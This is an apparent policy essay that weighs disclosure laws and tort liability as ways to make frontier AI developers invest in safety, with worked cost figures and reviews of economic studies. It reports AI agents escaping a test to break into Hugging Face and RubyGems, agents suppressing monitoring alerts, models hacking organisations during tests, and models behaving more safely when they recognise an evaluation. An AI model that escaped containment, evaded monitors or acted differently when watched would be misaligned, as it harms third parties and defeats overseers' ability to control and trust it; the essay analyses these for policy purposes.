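Evidence about AI will take longer to collect. Rose needed three decades of data to detect a modest effect on accidents, and Hausman had to rely on minor failures because disasters are so rare. AI has had only a few years of serious incidents. Developers also replace their models every few months, so one model's good record is weaker evidence of how safe the next will be than a reactor's good year is of how safe it will be the following year.

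The largest difference is that the United States has no agency for frontier AI comparable to its nuclear regulator. The White House Accord is voluntary, and in 2026 the developers themselves decided when to stop and resume. When a nuclear inspector finds a weak safeguard, the owner can lose hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. An AI developer can usually keep selling its model while fixing a similar weakness, so it has much less reason to find the weakness early.

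## Disclosure rules

Developers have little to lose from a weakness that nobody outside the company knows about. Disclosure rules require them to tell the public or officials more. California has had such a rule for frontier AI since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and a federal version is pending in Congress.

### How publication affects spending

Fung, Graham and Weil explain in *Full Disclosure* (2007) why some of these rules work and others only produce paperwork. For a rule to work, the company first has to reveal something people did not know. Somebody then has to understand the information and be able to use it in a decision, such as where to eat. Finally, that decision has to hurt or benefit the company enough to change what it does.

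In the worked example, the careless developer gains $140 million by spending nothing on safety. Suppose its published report reveals the omission 80% of the time, half of its customers then understand what they read, and half of those can move to a rival. The developer then loses an average of 20% of its profit, so publication makes carelessness unprofitable only if that profit is more than $700 million. If only a quarter of the customers who understand the report can move, the threshold doubles to $1.4 billion.

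When the harm falls on third parties, disclosure usually fails at the step where somebody has to act on the information. A pensioner at risk of fraud could read and fully understand the developer's report, but he isn't a customer, so he can't respond by cancelling a subscription. He can still vote or complain to a newspaper, which may work eventually.

Disclosure has sometimes helped people who were not a company's customers. In 1989 the US government first published how much of about 300 toxic chemicals individual factories released. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Investors may have feared lawsuits and stricter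 rules more than lost sales. The factories estimated their own emissions, so some of the reported cuts may not have been real. Unlike a factory's neighbours, who know where the factory is, the people at risk from an AI model could be anywhere.

### Restaurants and heart surgeons

The best-known success of disclosure comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5%. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

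The last figure has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) points out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state shortly before the grades appeared. Admissions then fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The evidence that diners and restaurants responded to the grades is stronger than the evidence that fewer people fell ill. Conditions were also unusually favourable for such a response, since a diner sees a single letter at the door, can eat elsewhere, and is the person who would get food poisoning.

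Report cards for heart surgeons had a worse result. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass operations, adjusted for how sick the patients were. The adjustment left out some of what a surgeon can see at the bedside, so a surgeon could improve his record by turning away the patients most likely to die.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. After the report cards were published, bypasses went to healthier patients, whose earlier hospital spending was about 4–5% lower than that of previous bypass patients. More patients also went to hospitals suited to their condition, which was a benefit. But costs rose and the sickest patients did worse, and the researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

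New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, but this doesn't show that the report cards improved surgery. The rate covers only patients who had the operation, so it could have fallen because surgeons took easier cases. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by following everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon agreed to operate. AI developers can be selective in a similar way, because they choose which tests to run and decide when an updated model is new enough to need testing again.

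### What the laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

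The framework has to cover ten subjects, including outside testing, the security of model weights and the developer's own use of its models. The developer decides what to promise on each. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's law, but amendments signed in March 2026 brought the two close together, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains almost the same list of subjects as California's law but is stricter about incidents. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, funded by the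 large developers, to administer the law. To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts and pay its share of the office's costs.

The European Union's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The EU presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The EU therefore requires some safety work directly, and much of the information goes to officials instead of the public.

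| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Federal FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | In force since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Proposal in a House committee |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay | Reporting required |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day in the June draft |

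The state penalties are small for companies of this size. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. At that rate, the EU's maximum penalty would be close to $1 billion a year.

### The dispute over federal law

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and others, would require published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits nationwide. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

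Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published an outline under which federal law would be a floor, displacing only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her party won majorities in both houses in November, which gives her more leverage from January.

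Supporters of a single national rule fear a patchwork of fifty different laws. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes opponents who think states should stay free to act when Congress stalls. So far, state laws on frontier safety are fairly similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that New York and California require as identical, so a developer can largely write them once. Politics explains the similarity. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest state bills, which mirror existing industry practice, have become law while stricter ones have failed.

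A federal ceiling would save developers some duplicated reporting, but it would also stop states from correcting a weak federal rule or testing, for example, whether a 72-hour deadline produces better reports than a 15-day one. Because so little is known about which disclosures change behaviour, a federal floor, which states could exceed, seems the better choice.

### Telling the public, officials or rivals

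Disclosure to a regulator can work where disclosure to customers fails, because an official has the time to understand a technical report and can act for people who are not customers. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential. But unlike a nuclear inspector, who can close a plant, the office cannot stop a release.

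Both state laws require developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, did little economic damage and began in a test of hacking ability, so whether OpenAI had to report it is debatable, even though it was the best-known AI safety incident of the year. Officials would learn far more if developers also had to report near misses.

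Public disclosure also informs rivals, who can copy a developer's safety methods and judge from its test results how capable its model is. Knowing each other's capabilities can make a race between developers more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or help them keep an agreement to hold back. Confidential reports to officials keep the results from rivals, but also from customers and investors who might respond to them.

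### The record in AI

Developers were becoming less open before these laws took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the index had changed its questions and added less open companies. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14, and the leading American developers scored in between. Wan and colleagues suggest that these leading developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain nothing from a high one. A company with poor precautions could still score well by describing them in full, because the index measures openness.

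The published safety plans were also thin. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, so companies could have improved substantially without developing new practices. Most companies had not stated how much risk they would accept or what would make them stop.

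The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "high". The Midas Project said that, at that rating, OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

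OpenAI denied any breach. It said that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating, and no finding against OpenAI under SB 53 had become public by early December. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because OpenAI wrote the promise, interpreted it and ran the tests.

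In November the attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, under laws older and more general than SB 53. The remedies may explain the choice of laws. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), while the lawsuit asks the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits.

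### Objections to disclosure

Critics of regulation expect disclosure laws to produce mostly paperwork. The free-market R Street Institute lists the RAISE Act among the worst state AI policies. Some critics of the developers have a related worry. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53 and left the more detailed promises in its voluntary policy. Gallagher draws on the Midas Project's findings and is hardly neutral, but the laws do give developers a reason to do this. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, so developers can avoid almost all of the legal risk of a specific promise by making a vague one instead.

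xAI shows the difficulty from the other side. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, it published a clear rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule did not cover coding models. A later model scored 49%. That might be a coincidence, but a company with a published threshold has a reason to train for the test.

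The policy writer Dean Ball defends the loose design by arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good technical standards. This is a good argument against writing the tests into law. It is a weaker argument against requiring each developer to state how much risk it accepts and what result would make it stop, because that requirement will still make sense when the models have changed. Mandatory outside audits could check these statements, though an auditor can do little if they are too vague to show whether a developer has violated them.

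Trade secrets have caused less trouble for SB 53 than for another California law, which requires developers to describe their training data. xAI sued to block that law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The complaint has some merit, because training data is a large part of what makes one model better than another, but a summary of safety tests reveals much less. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, provided they explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years. A developer could abuse this to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

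A more serious objection is that disclosure rules can discourage candour. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes how the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to look for such problems. The consequences of finding a danger can also discourage honesty inside a company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said that its promise to pause put enormous pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think it had made unreasonable judgements.

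Compulsory disclosure helps because it reduces what a developer gains by staying silent while its rivals disclose. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that good records also protect careful developers in court. This is plausible when the records show care, but it offers little reassurance to a developer that has just found something alarming.

American aviation offers a compromise. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could waive the fine for a promptly reported near miss but leave the developer liable for any harm. This would weaken deterrence less than the White House task force's proposal to ease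 liability itself.

Finally, a published test result is of little use if the model behaves differently once it is in use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models test transcripts and real conversations. Given one test transcript and one real conversation, the best model would have identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models were less likely to secretly take forbidden actions when they recognised a test. A developer can therefore honestly report results that make a model look safer than it is.

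If a model can recognise when it is being tested, this weakens tests of what it tends to do more than it weakens other disclosures. Incident reports describe real use, and a plan for securing model weights does not depend on the model's behaviour. Developers could also publish how often a model appeared to recognise a test, so readers would know how much to discount the result.

### Entry, methods and the next dollar

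Disclosure rules leave prices and methods to the developer. The $500 million revenue threshold in both state laws largely addresses the ordoliberal worry about newcomers, since a smaller company that trains a frontier model has to do little more than publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. New York's filing requirement covers ownership and contact details. It resembles a licence, but it gives officials no say over whether the model is safe enough.

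The effect of disclosure on safety spending depends on the share of the harm that the developer already bears. Suppose customers' response to published results adds five percentage points to that share. In the worked example, a developer that starts at 4% still spends nothing, while one that starts at 10% raises its spending from zero to $41 million and cuts the risk by a third. Disclosure is therefore worth more once another rule already makes the developer pay for part of the harm. It also steers spending towards whatever the report shows, so an extra published test may win customers while better security for the model weights, described in one line, wins none.

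## Liability for harm

Customers who react to a published report only slightly raise *b*, the share of the harm that a developer bears. A court can raise it far more by ordering the developer to compensate the people its model has harmed. Tort law already applies to AI companies, and it lets people sue over injuries even when they have no contract with whoever caused them. How much it raises *b* depends on what a victim has to prove and whether the developer can pay.

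### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner is careless if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Applying this test to each additional dollar of precaution gives the efficiency condition from the worked example, so reasonable care there means spending $230 million.

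Suppose a court can work out that figure. A developer that spends $230 million owes nothing after an accident. If it spends slightly less, it owes the whole $50 billion, so its expected damages jump from zero to about $100 million. It therefore spends the full $230 million. Under strict liability it spends the same amount, because that minimizes its spending plus expected damages, but it also expects to pay victims about $100 million.

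That $100 million can determine whether the developer builds the model. The earlier model, worth $1 billion to the world and $300 million to its developer, would cost the developer $330 million under strict liability, so the developer would drop it. Under negligence the developer would pay $230 million and go ahead, which is the better result. But negligence also lets through models that are not worth their risk. If a model were worth $280 million in total, all to the developer, the company would build it for a profit of $50 million and leave the public with $100 million of expected harm. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence controls how carefully a company does something risky but not how much of it the company does.

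A jury can check whether a developer ran the same tests as its rivals, but it can hardly judge whether the developer should have invented a better test, trained a smaller model or waited another three months. Suppose the court can judge only the first $150 million of spending. Under negligence, the developer spends only that much, which leaves a risk of 0.45% and expected harm of $223 million, and the total cost rises from $330 million to $373 million. Under strict liability, it spends $230 million, because it pays the same damages for an accident whatever the jury thinks of its methods.

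So only strict liability rewards developers for taking precautions that a court would not have blamed them for omitting. This matters more for AI than for trucking, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, and the most valuable precaution may be research into a method that does not yet exist. Strict liability also fits Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge, because the court does not have to identify the right method.

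Strict liability also makes a victim's case easier to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that has drafted a model bill for catastrophic harm, calls proving negligence an impossible burden when a few companies hold the evidence. That is an overstatement, because American courts can order a defendant to hand over its documents. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a company afraid of a negligence suit may avoid investigating or writing down its risks. Under strict liability it gains less from ignorance, since it pays whether or not it knew of the risks.

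American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but van der Merwe and colleagues say courts are reluctant to add to the list. Courts also rarely apply it to a dangerous object once the maker has sold it. Product liability mixes strict liability and negligence, and varies from state to state. Most courts have not treated software as a product, although in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company, Character Technologies, go forward.

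### Shavell's four conditions

Liability requires a company to pay damages after it causes harm, while safety regulation uses inspections and standards to prevent harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely the company is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

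Liability has the advantage if companies know more than officials, because it leaves the decision to the better informed party. Developers know their own models best, and a technical standard may be out of date within months. Officials may still know more about some hazards, such as which details of weapon design are dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that liability works through the developer's own estimate of the risk, so the company that most underestimates the danger will be the most eager to go ahead.

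Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. This limit hardly matters when an agent deletes a customer's files, but it matters a great deal in a catastrophe, where the damage could exceed the company's assets, and this is a reason to favour regulation.

A company that expects to escape a lawsuit also has less reason to be careful. Shavell had in mind harms that are spread over many people, take years to appear or have no obvious culprit. Intrusions by AI agents are an example, because a victim who does not know about the intrusion, or whose agent was behind it, cannot sue. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that when Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, two of them had not noticed. In May 2026 an attack on RubyGems, a registry of free software, involved hundreds of packages. Dickinson Wright's *It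 Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) recounts that independent researchers later traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating.

Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike. This argument is strong for driving, where there are millions of drivers to supervise, but much weaker for frontier AI, where one inspectorate could watch all five or six developers.

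Shavell concluded that most serious risks call for both liability and regulation. Applied to AI, his conditions mainly favor regulation for catastrophic harm and liability for everyday harm, where the customer knows who caused the loss and the developer can easily pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar view, and say they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one of the two for frontier AI. They also think the two reinforce each other. Breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence, so the threat of damages gives a developer another reason to obey rules that officials have trouble enforcing.

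### Losses larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages a court might award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Suppose the accident in the worked example would cost $5 trillion instead of $50 billion. A developer that could pay for all of it would spend about $691 million on safety. A developer with $800 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so it treats the accident as an $800 billion one and spends $508 million. The remaining risk is then 6.25 times as high, which is the ratio of $5 trillion to $800 billion.

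| Developer's assets | Spending on safety | Remaining risk | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion or more | $691 million | 0.002% | $791 million |
| $2 trillion | $599 million | 0.005% | $849 million |
| $800 billion | $508 million | 0.0125% | $1,133 million |
| $100 billion | $300 million | 0.1% | $5,300 million |

The poorest developer in the table also has the lowest total costs, at $400 million including the damages it expects to pay, compared with $608 million for the developer with $800 billion. It can undercut its richer rival while leaving the public with eight times the risk. The ordoliberal Eucken wanted liability to prevent this sort of competition.

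These figures assume strict liability. A negligence rule preserves the incentive to invest in safety slightly better, because a developer that meets the court's standard pays no damages. A company with $2 trillion would spend the full $691 million to meet it. At $800 billion, falling short of the standard and risking bankruptcy becomes cheaper, and negligence loses its advantage over strict liability. Compulsory insurance might restore some of the lost incentive, and it is debatable whether the largest developers are judgment-proof for anything short of a catastrophe.

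### Harm that courts would miss

Victims usually have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their loss. Suppose a model raises the share of attempted frauds that succeed from 10% to 15%. The model then causes a third of the losses, but no victim can show that it probably caused their own, so the developer pays nothing. If the share rose to 25%, each victim could show a 60% chance that the model caused their loss, and the developer might have to pay for all the frauds, including those that would have succeeded anyway.

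Misuse by third parties raises a further difficulty, because courts tend to excuse a company when somebody else's crime comes between its product and the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable. Developers would have trouble calling misuse unforeseeable, since they publish warnings about it. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts apply foreseeability flexibly, and that some have shielded gun makers from suits over easily predictable misuse. Even a successful suit may not recover all the damages. If a jury assigns 80% of the blame to a criminal who has no money, in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer's *b* is 20%. In the worked example, the developer then spends $69 million on safety instead of $230 million.

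The prospect of damages gives a developer no additional reason to prevent harm that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. The developer's owners and employees already have a reason to be careful, since they would die too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues thought a company might be liable for negligence if its researchers asked a model to write a computer worm during a test and the worm escaped and damaged other people's computers. Two years later OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, taking about 17,000 actions in under two days.

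Hugging Face has the most straightforward claim. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed, or failed to act on, earlier signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. A jury could easily find that careless. OpenAI could reply that the test environment had only one link to the outside, and that nobody knew of the flaw the models found there. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that the next developer will have more trouble with that defence, because developers now know that models can escape in this way.

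A California law in force since January 2026 bars OpenAI from defending itself in the state's courts by arguing that its agents acted on their own. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is harder to use. It lets a victim with losses of at least $5,000 sue, but it generally requires intent. Cohen and colleagues see a possible way round this in a provision on reckless damage, since OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards. But even under that provision, the access itself must be intentional. No court has decided whose intention counts when an AI agent breaks in. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston,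 that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human without anybody being liable.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Hugging Face then worked with OpenAI on the clean-up. Companies that depend on each other often prefer not to sue, which is another reason harm can go uncompensated.

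A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued instead in September. It relies on California's hacking and unfair competition laws and asks for a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change how the company develops AI. LASST claims it was harmed because it diverted staff time to explaining the incident to regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. That claim has some support, since California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer under the unfair competition law on similar grounds in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

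State attorneys general can ask for more, as California's has. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a judge to bar the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than damages would. It would also amount to a licensing requirement, imposed by a judge instead of a regulator.

The damages would be small. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace secret credentials and hire outside investigators. Nobody has published the cost, but if it was $10 million, full compensation would be one 20,000th of $200 billion, the low end of the damage Amodei fears from a similar attack within a year. Tort damages would cover only the clean-up, even though OpenAI also learned in July that its agents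 could escape and attack strangers.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues for strict liability for the dangers specific to advanced AI, and for punitive damages (an award on top of compensation) when a developer causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe. A developer would be unable to pay for an actual catastrophe, so it would have to pay for the risk after a near miss.

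Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's way of testing agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, and that the developer has $800 billion. It would be unable to pay $4.2 trillion of the damages, which is an expected shortfall of $4.2 billion a year. Suppose the same practices also cause a break-in like the one at Hugging Face once every ten years on average. If a court adds $42 billion in punitive damages each time, the developer expects to pay an extra $4.2 billion a year, which brings its expected liability to what it would be if it could pay for the whole catastrophe. A precaution that halved both risks would reduce its expected punitive damages by $2.1 billion a year.

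Someone has to estimate the 1 in 1,000 figure, and juries have no record to go on. Experts disagree by factors of ten or more, and a tenfold error makes the award ten times too large or too small. Weil can fairly reply that leaving the risk out amounts to estimating it at zero, which is certainly wrong. A regulator deciding how strict to be also needs a similar estimate, but can revise it as evidence comes in.

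American law is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Punitive damages of $42 billion would be 4,200 times compensation of $10 million. Earlier decisions let courts consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, which gives Weil an argument, but no court has taken that reasoning nearly so far.

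Some catastrophes may have no near misses, or may have different causes from the small accidents that reach court. A developer facing a $42 billion award for a break-in would cut every link between its tests and the internet, but might do nothing about a model's knowledge of pathogens. Weil would impose the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would most reduce catastrophic risk, which helps if courts can identify those accidents. Awards also have to be larger when near misses are rarer. If near misses came once in 200 years instead of once in ten, each award would have to be $840 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again.

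The objection that worries me most in practice is concealment.

A developer that owes $42 billion for an intrusion the victim has not noticed has a strong incentive to conceal it, and Anthropic's disclosure of its own break-ins would have been very expensive under this proposal. Raising the award to allow for hidden cases would strengthen that incentive. The proposal therefore needs a duty to report near misses, with penalties for failing to report, and probably a discount for developers that report promptly. It also needs to settle who should get the money, since Hugging Face would receive thousands of times its loss. Some American states already take a share of punitive damages for public funds, and that would work here.

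### Evidence from other industries

No one has measured what liability does to safety spending at AI developers, but economists have studied liability in other industries. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers' research spending with their expected liability costs. At the average level of liability, these costs raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%, but at very high levels they reduced it. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to design products that would not get them sued.

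Very high liability can harm companies other than the one being sued. Around 1990, patients sued DuPont and other large chemical companies over jaw and breast implants that contained their materials. DuPont had supplied only a few cents' worth of Teflon for each jaw implant. Several suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants because the possible damages far exceeded the sales. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patenting of implants then fell sharply relative to other medical devices, while the suppliers' patenting did not fall. A frontier developer is in a similar position when it sells a hospital software company cheap access to its model. If the developer were liable for every injury, it might refuse to serve hospitals.

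Companies can also avoid liability by leaving dangerous work to small firms with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied industries that exposed workers to substances causing disease many years later. Small corporations multiplied in these industries as liability grew, and they estimate that the wish to avoid liability raised the number of small corporations in the whole American economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. The evidence is indirect, since small companies can multiply for many reasons. A frontier training run costs too much to hand to a tiny subsidiary, but a developer could leave the riskiest uses of AI agents to small companies with little to lose.

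Contracts already shift some liability to customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose updated terms make the business customer solely responsible for the AI's mistakes. An injured third party can still sue the developer despite such a clause, but the customer may have to reimburse what the developer pays. Tsoy's result that shifting liability changes only the fees assumes that both sides can bargain over safety and are able to pay. A small company presented with standard terms can often do neither.

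Reducing a manufacturer's liability can reduce accidents. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against makers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that the probability of an accident fell by about 14% once a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Business customers who give an AI agent their passwords might also take more care if they could recover less from its developer. People who have never used the model could not take such precautions, so the finding supports limiting what customers can recover more than limiting what non-users can recover.

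### Whether liability can replace new rules

Treasury Secretary Bessent has argued for liability and against exemptions from it. He told Congress that large developers must not capture their regulators, as FedScoop reported, and said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. When developers asked for help in slowing down, he replied, "They can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law works better than new rules, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agrees.

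There is a good case for this position. It lets developers choose their own methods and requires no new agency for them to lobby, and the threat of a lawsuit applies to dangers that no legislator has thought of. Shavell's conditions support it for most of the harm that AI has done so far. It fails to deter harm that exceeds a developer's assets, and its supporters have not explained what else would. It also assumes that present law covers rogue agents, which is doubtful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the developers, argued in September 2026 for combining liability with regulation, and Shavell's analysis supports his view on catastrophic risk.

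The administration's position has become less clear. Bessent told Congress not to give developers "a blank check", but only two months later the White House task force recommended easing liability in return for disclosure.

OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI. Bessent accused the developers of wanting an exemption from liability in return for slowing down, but the waiver in Amodei's essay was for safety talks between competitors, which antitrust law might forbid, and would not have excused harm to anyone. There are respectable arguments for limiting liability. Developers do not capture all the benefits of their models, juries may judge the technology badly, and states can reach different answers. But a cap reduces *b* most for the largest accidents, where it is already too low because developers have limited assets. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider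 a broad, unconditional shield ill-advised. They are also wary of protecting developers from suits in return for certification, because this removes the incentive to do more than the certificate requires.

### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed no law on liability for AI agents by early December 2026, but members of both parties had proposed several.

| Proposal | When a developer would be liable | Stage |
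|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | When its AI causes harm, even if it took reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | When it omits reasonable safeguards against hacking that it knew, or had reason to know, its agent could do | Announced October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | When its product has a faulty design, lacks warnings, breaks a warranty or is unreasonably dangerous | Introduced 2025 |
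| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | When it breaches a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm | Draft, March 2026 |

Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act comes closest to strict liability. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue. Neither contracts nor customers' choices protect these people. The act would give developers a reason to take even those precautions that no court could judge. The judgment-proof problem would remain, however, because a liable developer might still be unable to pay.

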